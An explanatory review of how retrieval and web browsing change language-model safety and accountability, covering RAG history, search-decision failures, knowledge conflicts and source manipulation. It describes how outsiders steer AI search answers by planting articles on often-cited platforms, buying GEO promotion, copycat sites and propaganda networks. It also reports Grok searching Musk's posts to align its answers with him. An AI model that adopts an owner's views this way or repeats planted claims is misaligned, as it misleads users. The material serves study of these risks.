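# Language models that read sources at query time: what retrieval and browsing change for safety and accountability

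## What changes when a model reads before it answers

A language model is a program that continues a text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Its output depends on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that developers adjust during training as the model learns to predict words in a very large body of text. The weights then normally stay fixed until the developer trains the model again. They retain traces of much of the training text, so a model can name the United Kingdom's currency without looking it up. The facts and phrasings that a model can reproduce from its weights alone are called its parametric memory, because weights are also known as parameters.

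Guu, Lee and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *REALM* that when a network stores facts in its parameters, it is hard to determine which facts it holds or where, and storing more facts takes a larger network. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) lists two further drawbacks of parametric memory, which matter more for accountability: updates are expensive, and it is hard to trace a statement to the document it came from.

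The other influence on an answer is the context, which is all the text the model can read as it writes: the developer's standing instructions, the user's question, the conversation so far, and any documents that a person or a program has added. A closed-book model answers from its weights and the user's prompt, with no outside text. A retrieving system is a model plus the software that fetches outside text for it at query time, from a fixed store or the open web. A browsing model itself chooses what to search for and which pages to open, over several steps.

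The similar-sounding term "closed-weight" normally means that the developer has not published the model's weights, so outsiders can use the model only through the developer's website or programming interface (API). A model may retrieve sources whether or not its weights are published.

Suppose a homeowner asks a chatbot whether Marrow Lane Roofing, a fictional local firm, is trustworthy. The name probably appeared rarely or never in a closed-book model's training data. The model may respond that it has little or no information about the firm, give general advice on choosing a roofer, or produce a plausible but unfounded description. A retrieving system might find the firm's own website, a page of customer reviews, a trade directory that charges for listings, and a newspaper report of a court case. Its answer will probably be more specific and more current, and it will depend on which of these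 pages the search returns.

### The contrast as functions

Write $x$ for what the user and the developer supply, and $y$ for the answer. The weights of a closed-book model assign a probability to every possible answer, and the program draws one:

$$y \sim p(y \mid x)$$

A retrieving system draws its answer from

$$y \sim p(y \mid x, D)$$

where $D$ is the fetched text. The weights can be identical in both lines. What is new is $D$, and $D$ has causes of its own:

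$$D = R(x, w_t, s, u)$$

Here $R$ is the retrieval machinery, $w_t$ the state of the web at moment $t$, $s$ the search engine, and $u$ the user's settings, such as language, location or whether search is on. A neighbour who puts the homeowner's question to the same model a week later, word for word, may get a different verdict because the newspaper published its report in between. (Both lines describe random draws, so answers can vary between identical runs as well.)

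The two lines also differ in who writes the model's input. In the closed-book case the user and the developer write it, but with retrieval strangers write part of it, some of whom have a stake in the answer, such as Marrow Lane Roofing, which wrote one of the four pages. Strangers also wrote most of the training data, but a sentence there is one of billions and had its effect months before anyone asked the question, whereas a sentence in $D$ may be an hour old and take up a good part of the context.

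A 2026 study offers some evidence of how much $D$ can matter when the model stays the same. In *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Instant 401 questions from BBQ, a test of social bias, and SafetyBench, a test of safety knowledge. They asked each question through the ChatGPT website and through the API, with search on and off, three times per condition. Turning search on lowered SafetyBench accuracy from 88.5% to 80.6% through the API, but only from 85.9% to 84.4% on the website. For the same question, the two routes had just 4% of their cited web addresses in common. The website and the API also differ in their hidden instructions and moderation, and some of the mismatch is presumably ordinary variation between runs, so the 4% figure doesn't isolate the effect of retrieval. The accuracy drop within the API is better evidence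 of that effect because the questions and the interface stayed the same.

Search can also sharply raise a model's test scores. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran Tongyi DeepResearch, a browsing model from Alibaba, on six sets of medical questions with and without web access. With access, its score rose from 72.5% to 87.3% on one set and from 15.4% to 24.8% on a much harder one, although part of the gain came from pages that contained the test's answers. A model's score is therefore hard to interpret unless the tester reports whether the model could read sources and which ones.

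### From lookup tables to browsing

The early systems consulted stored text in order to predict the next word better. Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization through Memorization*, built a nearest-neighbour language model. It keeps a store of text fragments, each paired with the word that followed it. To continue a new text, the system finds the stored fragments most similar to it, turns the words that followed them into a probability distribution, and mixes that with the model's own prediction:

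$$p(y \mid x) = \lambda\, p_{\text{kNN}}(y \mid x) + (1-\lambda)\, p_{\text{LM}}(y \mid x)$$

The number $\lambda$ sets how much the lookup affects the prediction. A model trained on 100 million tokens of Wikipedia, with a store of about 3 billion tokens to search, predicted unseen text better than a model trained on all 3 billion. Its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 13.7, compared with 15.2 for the other model. Giving a Wikipedia-trained model a store of books made it much better at predicting text from books, with no retraining. An engineer could therefore change part of the information the system uses by swapping the store.

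REALM, a few months later, brought the retrieval of whole readable passages into training itself: the training procedure rewarded the retriever for passages that made the correct word more probable. Then Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, gave the field its standard name. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) means fetching passages relevant to a question and placing them in the model's input before it answers. Their store was Wikipedia as of December 2018, cut into 21 million passages of about 100 words. A retriever converts the question and every passage into lists of numbers, scores how well they match, and so gives each passage $z$ a probability $p(z \mid x)$. The language model then works out how likely an answer is with each of the top $k$ passages in its input, and the system adds up the results:

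$$p(y \mid x) \approx \sum_{z \,\in\, \text{top-}k} p(z \mid x)\; p(y \mid x, z)$$

An answer scores well if passages that match the question make it likely. Each passage $z$ is a small $D$, and the sum combines several of them so that the score doesn't depend on only one.

A simpler method drops the sum and pastes the retrieved text into the context. *In-Context Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (Ram, Levine and colleagues, 2023) found that putting documents in front of the input gave large gains without changing the model or training it further. The method suits models that researchers can reach only through an API, and it is how closed-weight models use retrieval.

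Both sides of the argument below can use an experiment by Lewis and colleagues. They listed 82 world leaders' posts that had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018 and asked their system who held each one, keeping the model's weights the same throughout. When the system searched the 2016 Wikipedia, it named 70% of the 2016 leaders correctly; when it searched the 2018 Wikipedia, it named 68% of the 2018 leaders correctly. With the wrong year's Wikipedia, accuracy fell to 12% for the 2016 leaders and 4% for the 2018 leaders.

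The system still used its parametric memory, however. On a standard set of search-engine questions, it correctly answered 11.8% of those for which no retrieved passage contained the answer. A retrieving system draws on both its weights and the text it retrieves. These can disagree, as can two retrieved pages, and either case is called a knowledge conflict.

A fixed procedure did the fetching in these systems, whereas WebGPT, which OpenAI built in 2021, let the model choose its searches and pages. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained versions of GPT-3 to issue text commands to send a query to the Bing search engine, follow a link, scroll, find a phrase on the page, quote an extract, or stop. After each command, the environment returned an updated view of the current page. It added quoted extracts to a list with their page titles and domains, and when browsing ended, the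 model wrote its answer from the question and that list. Human judges preferred the best version's answers to answers written by people using the same browser 56% of the time.

Present-day browsing models run a similar loop. Wang and colleagues, following an earlier framework named ReAct, describe each step $t$ as some reasoning $\tau_t$, an action $a_t$ (a search, say, or opening a page), and an observation $o_t$ (whatever comes back). The model produces the next reasoning and action from the history so far:

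$$(\tau_t, a_t) \sim \pi(\,\cdot \mid H_{t-1}), \qquad H_{t-1} = \{q, (\tau_0, a_0, o_0), \dots, (\tau_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_{t-1})\}$$

Here $q$ is the question and $\pi$ is the model's rule for choosing, which its weights determine. The last action is the answer. For the roofing firm, the reasoning might be that complaints are worth checking, the action might be a search for the firm's name with the word "complaints", and the observation might be a list of ten links. A trace is a stored record of such a run, with its queries, results, the pages as the model read them, intermediate steps and answer.

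The loop complicates the formula for $D$. The weights now help determine which pages the model reads as well as how it interprets them. A model that searches for "reviews" assembles a different $D$ from one that searches for "court case". Each page can also affect the next query, so whoever writes the first page has some influence over what the model reads later.

Gage (2026), in *How AI web search works*, a post on an investment firm's blog, dates the arrival of search in ChatGPT and Gemini to October 2024, and in Anthropic's Claude to about six months later. Deep research agents extend this by running the loop many times and combining what they find into a cited report. Gage notes that in ChatGPT's default mode, the model decides whether to search. The same product can therefore answer one question closed-book and the next from fetched pages. Encarnación and colleagues found that even with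 search enabled, only 32% of API responses cited a source on the bias test, compared with 74% on SafetyBench.

### A longer prompt, or a different object

One view is that a retrieving system is no different to test, audit or hold someone responsible for, because fetched text is only a longer prompt. The method of Ram and colleagues fits this description almost literally, since it puts the documents in front of the question and leaves the model unchanged. Developers have always had to test models on inputs they did not write, and $D$ is one more. It is also easier to inspect than training data, because a person can read four web pages in a few minutes, while nobody can read through a training set to find out why a closed-book model called Marrow Lane Roofing reliable. Lewis and colleagues described their store as "human-readable" and "human-writable", and in the experiment with world leaders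 they corrected the system by replacing a file. Nakano and colleagues made the same case for browsing, arguing that "the entire browsing process can be inspected".

Most research on traceable answers relies on outside documents. Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025), in *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, reviewed 134 papers on linking generated text to evidence and counted 126 approaches that use outside documents and 25 that use what the weights contain. If the longer-prompt view is right, retrieval helps accountability a great deal, because the basis for an answer is in text that people can read rather than in the weights.

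Some supporters of this view have also raised concerns. Nakano and colleagues thought that their training method gave the model an incentive to cherry-pick references that human raters would find convincing, and that citations might lead users to trust answers too much. Information from retrieved text can also be stored in weights. *From Lookups to Lessons* (2026) describes a method in which a model with retrieved evidence in its context teaches a separate parametric memory, so that later answers benefit from the evidence without retrieval. Someone who inspected the context of those later answers would find no retrieved passage.

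The opposing answer is that behaviour no longer belongs to the weights, so tests, audits and blame aimed at the weights have the wrong target. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) expresses this as $B = f(M, S, C)$. Deployed behaviour $B$ depends on the weights $M$, the scaffolding $S$ around them (prompt, memory, retrieval, interface, tools) and the context of deployment $C$ (users, task, oversight). The paper gives the hypothetical example of two medical assistants with the same weights. One answers a question about a drug interaction directly, while the other has to ask about allergies and current medication before it recommends anything. No test of $M$ alone could distinguish them, and the same is true of two systems that differ only in what they retrieve.

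In *Compound AI Systems Optimization*, Lee, Yi and colleagues (2025) use the term "compound AI system", taken from Zaharia and colleagues (2024), for a system that handles a task with several interacting components. They model it as a graph in which the language model is one node and a retrieval step may be another. Viewed as a test of such a system, the experiment with world leaders looks alarming, because identical weights scored 68% or 4% on the 2018 leaders depending on a file that no inspection of the weights would reveal. If the chatbot wrongly calls Marrow Lane Roofing a fraud, the cause may be a competitor's fake review, a search engine that ranked it first, or an operator who chose that search engine. The developer who trained the weights may never have seen any of this.

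Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that accountability would be fairly clear if safety belonged to the model, but because it mostly does not, responsibility becomes "extremely messy". Their essay is mainly about deliberate misuse, and they expect the argument to hold less strongly for problems such as malicious text in a model's input. They also accept that studying models makes sense where the worry is people relying on flawed legal or medical advice, which is similar to the homeowner's case. A reply, *ai safety is sometimes a model property*, accepts many of their points but objects to blanket statements, since some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it.

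An experiment by Vishwarupe and colleagues favours that middle position. They gave several models the same added instructions to help users check the models' answers. One model's score for doing so rose to the maximum, while another's did not change. A model's surroundings therefore matter, but its weights determine what effect they can have.

Both camps can accept $p(y \mid x, D)$, but they disagree about whether $D$ is an input like any other. The longer-prompt view, that one can test the function and read its input when something goes wrong, is close to right if testers can sample in advance the kinds of text the web will supply and operators keep the text behind each answer. But if outsiders can put text into $D$ that no tester thought of, and that text is gone by the time anyone complains, a clean test of the weights is a poor guide to what the homeowner will see. Much therefore depends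 on how a page gets into $D$.

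## How pages are chosen and who can influence the choice

Before a retrieving system writes an answer, it has to settle whether to search at all, turn the question into queries, get a ranked list of results, pick the ones to read, and convert those pages into text. A page $z$ ends up in the fetched text $D$ only if it gets through every step. If $L$ is the list of results and $O$ the set of pages that the system opens, then, assuming that the text comes through intact,

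$$P(z \in D) = P(\text{search}) \cdot P(z \in L \mid \text{search}) \cdot P(z \in O \mid z \in L)$$

The AI company mostly controls whether a search happens, a search engine controls the list of results, and a browsing model has a large influence on which results it opens. The page's author controls none of these steps outright, but can improve the page's chances by choosing where to publish and what to write.

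### Deciding whether to search

In January 2026, hours after US forces captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, *Wired* asked several chatbots about the raid, and ChatGPT replied that it had not happened. *Wired* attributed the error to the model's training data, which ended in September 2024. Two days after the raid, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University asked ChatGPT the same question and got the correct answer, because this time the system searched the web. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in between, so Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) attributes the difference to inconsistent decisions about when to search. One question asked twice is too little evidence to show how often this happens.

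Live searches cost money and make the user wait, so most products automatically predict from the prompt whether a search is worthwhile. The companies do not disclose how this step works. Perplexity, an AI search company, told *Wired* that its system had flagged the magazine's question as "likely fraud" and therefore used less computation on it. The resulting answer denied the raid and suggested that the user had run into misinformation. Columbia Journalism Review calls such a failure a product defect because the companies advertise live search as the feature that keeps answers current.

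Answers about recent events depend heavily on this step. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six commercial chatbots over 14 days in February 2026, using 2,100 multiple-choice questions drawn from same-day BBC News stories in six languages. With search on, the best chatbots answered about 95% correctly, although scores averaged 16 to 17 points lower in a one-day check without answer options. On the North American questions, turning search off lowered accuracy by 31 to 46 points. The chatbots still answered 51% to 61% of these correctly, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. A model that skips the search will therefore often be right, so its user has little reason to notice when it should have searched.

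### From a question to a list of results

People write to chatbots in full sentences, often with some background. The system rewrites each message into one or more search queries, sends them to a search engine, and may then re-score the results for relevance and credibility. Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, describe this as the usual pipeline, though they could observe only the questions and answers.

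A mistake in the question can remain when the model rewrites it as a search query. If the homeowner asks why a court fined Marrow Lane Roofing, when the court in fact cleared the firm, the obvious query is the firm's name plus "court fine". Suzgun and colleagues tested something similar by altering one fact in questions about real news. One question was about the make-up of a group of six avalanche survivors, when the article had described the nine people who died. Four leading chatbots that scored 88% to 96% on ordinary questions scored between 19% and 70% on the altered ones. GPT-5 scored lowest and accepted the false premise 64% of the time.

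The researchers attribute this to the models accepting the user's version of events and then searching for material that fits it. They scored the answers but not the search queries, so this explanation is partly a guess. One result does suggest that the search step matters, though. xAI's Grok 4 detected only 59% of the false premises but had the highest score, apparently because its searches returned the correct facts anyway. Claude 4.5 Sonnet detected 78% and scored 46%.

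Retrieval was also the main source of error on the ordinary questions. Of 1,497 wrong answers, the study attributes 38.8% to a search that found nothing useful and 32.7% to a page on the right subject but with different details. Only 3.3% came from finding the right page and misreading it. These shares are rough, because three language models sorted the errors and all agreed in just over half the cases. But the gap between retrieval failures (71.5% in total) and misreadings is too wide for this disagreement to change the conclusion.

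One error of the second kind came from a question about the share of the world's merchant sailors who are Indian. The BBC Hindi article gave 7%, English-language shipping sites gave 10% to 12%, and the models answered from the English pages. All six chatbots did worst in Hindi, where average accuracy was 79%, compared with 89% to 91% in the other languages. For Hindi questions they cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. The researchers sent every query from servers in the United States, which may have tilted the results towards English, and BBC Hindi runs more local stories, which are harder to find in any language. Still, *Web search in Latin America* (2026) found a related pattern, with language models using less local and less diverse news than search engines did. Its researchers generated the questions from news headlines and translated them into the local language.

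Publishers also affect which pages are chosen. A website can use a file called robots.txt to tell automated visitors which pages to avoid, and the BBC has used one, along with legal threats, to keep AI companies out. Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers, GPT-5 in 0.2% and Claude 4.5 Sonnet in none. Suzgun and colleagues suspect that these differences reflect the companies' willingness to comply as much as the quality of their search. The Tow Center had earlier found signs that several chatbots ignored robots.txt files, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *We Compared Eight AI Search Engines. They’re All Bad at Citing News*. A company that respects publishers' wishes may give its users fewer original sources, although GPT-5 and Claude mostly reached the right answer through other pages.

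Some AI search products also cite their owner's websites more often than other products do. In March 2026 Liu and colleagues put 120 questions to ten products and recorded 17,211 citations. Wenxin, from the Chinese search company Baidu, took 24.4% of its citations from Baidu's own sites, 13.7 times the share that those sites received from the other products. Doubao, from TikTok's owner ByteDance, took 25.9% from ByteDance sites, 13.5 times the share elsewhere. Whether this reflects deliberate preference or a company indexing its own sites better than others do can't be told from these figures. Petrova (2026) reports in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google’s AI search summaries* that Google's AI summaries bypass the traditional rankings when picking sources, so a high position in the ordinary results doesn't guarantee a place in the summary above them.

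### Choosing and reading the pages

A bad page in the list does little harm if the system leaves it out of the answer. In *The Rising Threat to Emerging AI-Powered Search Engines*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2025) entered keywords from 100 known malicious websites, such as phishing pages, into seven AI search products. A risky site appeared somewhere in 47% of the responses, and 34% cited one in the answer itself, sometimes with a warning. Ordinary users would encounter such sites less often, because the keywords came from the malicious pages. On most of the products, rephrasing the keywords as a natural question made the results safer.

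The differences between the products are better evidence of how well each one filters its results. ChatGPT Search found about three risky addresses per query, more than most of its competitors, but cited only 13.2% of them in its answers. Perplexity Pro found fewer but cited 70.7% of them.

Luo and colleagues then built a website about an invented subject and, about three weeks later, a copycat site at a similar address. The copycat had "(Official Website)" in its title and a notice that the original was untrustworthy. Perplexity lets users choose the underlying model, and with all eight models the researchers tried, it identified the copycat as the official site and warned users about the original. The fault therefore lay either in the shared search machinery or in a tendency to accept what pages claim that all eight models had in common. The researchers also built a filter that dealt with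 about 83% of high-risk responses, but it also flagged 34% of harmless addresses as malicious, so an operator who used it would lose much legitimate material.

AI search can cite weak sources even when no one is trying to manipulate it. Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that reviews technology for families, tested Google's two AI search features from children's accounts between May and July 2026. Its report, *Google Search* (2026), audited more than 2,100 citations and found that 29% were to user-generated pages, such as Facebook posts, Reddit threads and YouTube clips. About 30% were to government agencies, universities and peer-reviewed research, which the nonprofit counts as high-quality sources. Google displayed all the citations in the same format, and the report objects that the features treat forum posts as equal in authority to medical institutions. A forum thread may be the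 best available evidence on whether a roofer turns up on time, but it is a poor basis for medical advice to a child, so how much this matters depends on the question.

In the last step, software extracts the text from the web page. It may drop images and layout or cut a long page short, which can remove a "sponsored" label or a correction at the bottom. For example, the trade directory that lists Marrow Lane Roofing may show in a banner that firms pay to appear, but the model may never receive the banner. Some products may also read a stored snapshot instead of the live page. Luo and colleagues suspected this when several products answered that they could not open addresses from their own results.

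### Grok looks itself up

In July 2025, users of the newly released Grok 4 noticed that it sometimes looked up Elon Musk's opinions before giving its own. In *Grok*, the programmer Willison (2025) describes asking it for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the Israel–Palestine conflict. The trace shows that Grok searched the social network X for Musk's posts on the subject, and it answered "Israel". When another user asked the same question, Grok searched for its own past statements and answered "Palestine". When Willison asked whom "one" should support instead of whom "you" support, Grok ran different searches and wrote a long comparison of each side's arguments. He found no instruction to consult Musk in the system prompt, the standing instructions that xAI gives the model.

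Grok also gave alarming answers when users asked for its surname. In a later post, Willison (2025) quoted xAI's explanation that both problems arose because the model searched when it had no answer of its own. According to xAI, when users asked what it thought, Grok reasoned that an AI has no opinions, but it identified itself as xAI's model and searched for what xAI or Musk had said in order to align itself with the company. When they asked for its surname, it searched the web and found a viral meme in which Grok had called itself "MechaHitler".

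The surname case shows more clearly how online content can change a model's behaviour while its weights stay the same. The weights and prompt led Grok to search, and the web supplied the name. A tester who asked for Grok's surname before the meme spread could not have got that answer from a search. The meme was also about something Grok had written earlier, so the system's past output had become a source for its new answer.

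xAI's first remedy was to change the prompt. It told Grok that outside sources about Grok "cannot be trusted" and that it should avoid searching when users ask about its identity or preferences. For the Musk searches, The Decoder's *Grok 4 is not officially instructed to follow Musk’s views* (2025) reports that the company also promised a fix to the underlying model. That seems right, since the meme explains the surname but not why a model would want to know its owner's opinion before answering.

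### Pages written for AI search

Companies have long paid consultants to raise their position in search results. Generative engine optimisation (GEO) is the equivalent trade for getting a client's pages into the citations and text of AI answers. Much of it is ordinary marketing. For example, Marrow Lane Roofing could reasonably rewrite its website so that a model finds its opening hours. Liu and colleagues found 13 GEO providers. Among the English-language ones that gave prices, starting prices ranged from $29 to $2,500 a month.

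To find out whether planted material gets through, Liu and colleagues invented a concept that had no presence on the web. They posted articles about it on nine publishing platforms that AI search products often cite, including Medium, YouTube and the Chinese question-and-answer site Zhihu. The articles contained distinctive phrases and numbers, so the researchers could recognise them in an answer. They did the same for an opinion on an existing topic and for an invented product, then queried ten AI search products daily for a week. (These were false claims, not hidden instructions, which work differently.)

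The table gives the results. The last two columns count only the answers from the day a product first cited the articles.

| Planted topic | Products that cited it, out of 10 | Answers citing it | Answers repeating its planted details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 8 | 62.9% | 32.2% |
| Opinion on an existing topic | 3 | 18.8% | 3.5% |
| Invented product | 3 | 36.4% | 4.7% |

*AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* (Southern, 2026) also reports that the tools mostly failed to pick up the other two topics. Across all three topics, 17.5% of answers during the week cited a planted article. The concept most likely did better because it had less competition. Nobody else had written about it, whereas the planted opinion had to compete with years of existing discussion. The product was also new, but the questions about it were shopping questions, to which pages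 about real products are relevant. Liu and colleagues caution that they can't single out a cause because the topics differed in several ways. They later planted ten more invented topics, and nine of these produced at least one citation or repeated detail.

A small roofing firm is probably closer to the invented concept than to the opinion, because so little is written about it online that a competitor's few posts could make up much of what a search finds.

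The choice of platform seems to have mattered more than the number of articles. Liu and colleagues wrote five matched pairs of articles, posting one of each pair on a platform that AI search often cites and the other on a platform it rarely or never cites. The article on the often-cited platform surfaced first in all five cases. The best of the other platforms needed 20 posts, and a self-hosted WordPress site got no citations within a week even after 40. Of the 22 favoured platforms the researchers tested, 15 had low or medium barriers both to opening an account and to posting.

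They also paid a GEO seller $14 to promote an invented imaging technique. Within 28 minutes, the seller had published 13 posts, and an hour later Doubao cited one of them and repeated its planted details. This was a single purchase, so it doesn't show how often such services succeed.

Writing the pages now takes very little work. Liu and colleagues drafted their articles with ChatGPT and edited them by hand. Some machine-made pages reach AI search even though nobody aimed them at it. In June 2026 Techdirt published a complaint from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, that a site called News-USA Today had quoted five nonexistent EFF experts in two months. A system that retrieved those articles would find a named expert, an organisation and a quotation, which all look like signs of reliability. *The AI Slop Loop* (Ray, 2026) describes AI search tools citing invented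 news about search-engine updates, a subject whose readers are themselves search specialists.

### Propaganda and topics that nobody covers

The best-known suspected attempt to influence chatbots on a large scale is the Pravda network, about 150 websites run from Moscow. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* puts the network's 2024 output at over 3.6 million articles, copied from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) cites an earlier warning that the network seemed to be aimed at chatbots rather than human readers. Critics call this "LLM grooming", a term that covers getting text into both training data and search results. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that leading chatbots repeated the network's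 false claims 33% of the time.

Other researchers doubt that figure. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) found little evidence of grooming and argues that chatbots cite such sites when reliable ones have not covered the topic, a gap known as a data void. That study was also small, with 13 prompts sent to four chatbots from two cities, according to UTS (2025). *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026) used a larger, automated audit and found that leading chatbots repeat and cite Kremlin propaganda much less than earlier work suggested. When the chatbots did give the Kremlin's view, they questioned it more than half the time. The paper attributes the earlier alarm mainly to small sets of questions.

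Yet two other studies from 2026 found high rates. Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on topics with little or no mainstream coverage. Both repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of answers. The British think tank Demos examined 3,000 answers from five models about claims by a Russian outlet under EU sanctions. About one answer in six supported the claims, 31% used them without mentioning their origin, and 52% rebutted them, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), a Ukrainian news report.

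These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies used different kinds of questions. Suppose a chatbot repeats propaganda in 70% of answers on uncovered topics and 2% of answers on everything else. If one question in a hundred concerns an uncovered topic, the overall rate is below 3%. Greene and Shapiro's finding would then describe what most users see, and the Global Disinformation Index's finding would apply to the few who ask about an obscure village or a newly invented scandal.

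"Grooming" and "data voids" also overlap more than the argument suggests, because somebody can create a void deliberately by inventing a story that no reliable outlet has had reason to cover, as Liu and colleagues did with their concept. The two explanations still favour different remedies. An operator can exclude a known set of sites, as the Global Disinformation Index proposes. But an exclusion list doesn't catch new sites, and a better safeguard for voids may be for the model to tell the user that it found only one source, or none it can identify as reliable.

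### Compared with poisoning the training data

Someone who wants a model to repeat a falsehood could also try to plant it in the training data. That can also be cheap, according to work by Carlini and others on poisoning web-scale training sets, which Luo and colleagues cite. The two methods differ much more in speed than in cost. The version of ChatGPT that *Wired* tested in January 2026 had learned nothing from text published after September 2024, so a falsehood planted in October 2024 would still have had no effect through the weights 15 months later. In the experiment with the invented concept, the AI search products that cited the articles took between a day and just over five days to do so.

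The short wait also lets a manipulator learn by trial and error. A person can post an article, ask the chatbot about it the next morning, and change the wording or the platform if the answer hasn't changed. Most of the GEO providers that Liu and colleagues surveyed sell this kind of monitoring. Someone poisoning training data, by contrast, has to guess what the developer will collect and keep, and may not learn whether the guess was right until the next model comes out.

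Planted text is easier to counteract when it is on a web page than when a model has learned it, because an operator can block the site without retraining the model. Deleting the page is less reliable. Liu and colleagues removed all their articles after the eleventh day, and although citations fell, several products still cited the deleted pages over the next four days, probably from stored copies. Deletion can also help the manipulator, since a competitor who smears Marrow Lane Roofing can take the posts down once customers have read the answers. Unless the operator kept the text that the model read, the firm will then struggle to show where the accusation came from.

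## How the model weighs what it reads against what it remembers

Search adds almost nothing for well-known facts. Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026), in *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, gave five commercial models 200 multiple-choice questions on common knowledge, and every model answered at least 98% correctly without searching. Search made a large difference for details from news stories of 17 and 18 November 2025, on which the same models did much worse without it. Those stories apparently came out after the models' training data ended.

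*Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (Hu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports smaller but still large gains on 144 harder questions about facts that typically change within days or weeks, in fields such as sport, finance and politics.

| Questions | Model | Correct without search | Correct with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent news (Pathirage and Srijomkwan) | GPT-5 mini | 37% | 83% |
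| Recent news | Grok 4 Fast | 24% | 83% |
| Fast-changing facts (Hu and colleagues) | GPT-5.4 | 48.6% | 70.1% |
| Fast-changing facts | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34.0% | 64.6% |
| Fast-changing facts | Claude Opus 4.6 | 26.4% | 49.3% |

The gain depends on the model as well as the question. Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, improved only from 11.8% to 16.0% on the fast-changing facts.

Models can rarely answer questions about facts that are both recent and obscure without search. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tested 11 models on 335 questions that depend on little-reported facts from the previous 90 days. All of them scored below 2% from memory and between 28% and 43% with search. People using only web search solved 31%.

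Search can also make a model miss questions that it would otherwise have answered correctly. In another experiment, *LiveBrowseComp* used an older set of questions and removed every document that supported the correct answer from the collection that the models searched. Six models averaged 26.1% without search and 6.2% when they searched the remaining documents. Some of the drop may have occurred because models declined to give guesses that they found no support for. But a model that ignored useless results would have scored about the same both times.

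### Swapping a fact to see which source wins

*Memory vs. Context?* (2026) lists three kinds of knowledge conflict. A page can conflict with the model's memory, two pages can conflict with each other, or the memory itself can be inconsistent, in which case the model's answer changes with the wording of the question.

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues introduced a widely used test of how models handle conflicts between page and memory in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (2021). They took questions whose answers were people, dates, numbers, organisations or places, and replaced every mention of the answer in each question's passage with a different answer. Suppose a model has learned that a bridge opened in 1912, and a researcher changes the year in the passage to 1921. The model followed the page if it answers 1921 and relied on memory if it answers 1912.

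How the passages are edited can change the result a great deal. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) at first edited only the text of their passages, and some of the titles still gave the true value. Correcting this roughly halved the share of answers that seemed to come from memory.

A similar problem may explain a long-standing disagreement. Longpre and colleagues found that models kept to their memory about 47% of the time, whereas Xie, Zhang and colleagues, in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (2023), found that models followed a contradicting page about 96% of the time. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, attributes the gap to the passages. Longpre and colleagues swapped one name in a text, so its other details still fit the old answer, while Xie and colleagues used fluent passages that supported the false answer throughout.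 This explanation is plausible, but Jeripity Venkata did not vary the passages to test it, and the two studies also used different models.

### When the page wins

Jeripity Venkata tested five recent models on 450 questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works, and put a sentence stating a false answer before each question. Claude Sonnet 4.6 repeated the false answer 99% of the time and GPT-5.5 98%. Missing knowledge explains part of this, since GPT-5.5 answered only 62% of the questions correctly without the false sentence. But both models repeated the false answer just as often on the third of the questions with the best-known subjects.

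The models accepted the false sentence less often in a second test, where they first answered from memory and then saw the sentence presented as a new source that disagreed. GPT-5.5 switched to the false answer on 95% of the questions about obscure subjects and 71% of those about well-known ones. Claude's figures were almost the same, while Gemini 2.5 Flash switched about 95% of the time for both kinds of question.

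The instructions mattered more than familiarity did. When told to use only the document, all five models followed it almost every time. When told to use their own knowledge because the document might contain errors, GPT-5.5 followed the document 6% of the time, Claude 8% and DeepSeek V3 71%. The high rates in the first test may therefore reflect obedience more than belief, because a model given a statement and then asked about it may assume the user wants that statement as the answer.

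A model is less likely to repeat a false value from a source if the value is implausible. Abbas and colleagues changed dates in retrieved passages and measured how often Qwen2.5-7B, an older open-weight model, gave the original date anyway. It did so in 4.6% of cases when the false date was two to five years off, 8.2% when it was 18 to 40 years off, and 16.3% when it was 120 to 200 years off. In Jeripity Venkata's first test, one of the false sentences that Llama 4 Maverick rejected named an Assyrian king from about 1800 BCE as the father of the American politician Rand Paul. Small errors are therefore more dangerous than absurd ones, because models are less likely to reject them and human readers are less likely to notice them.

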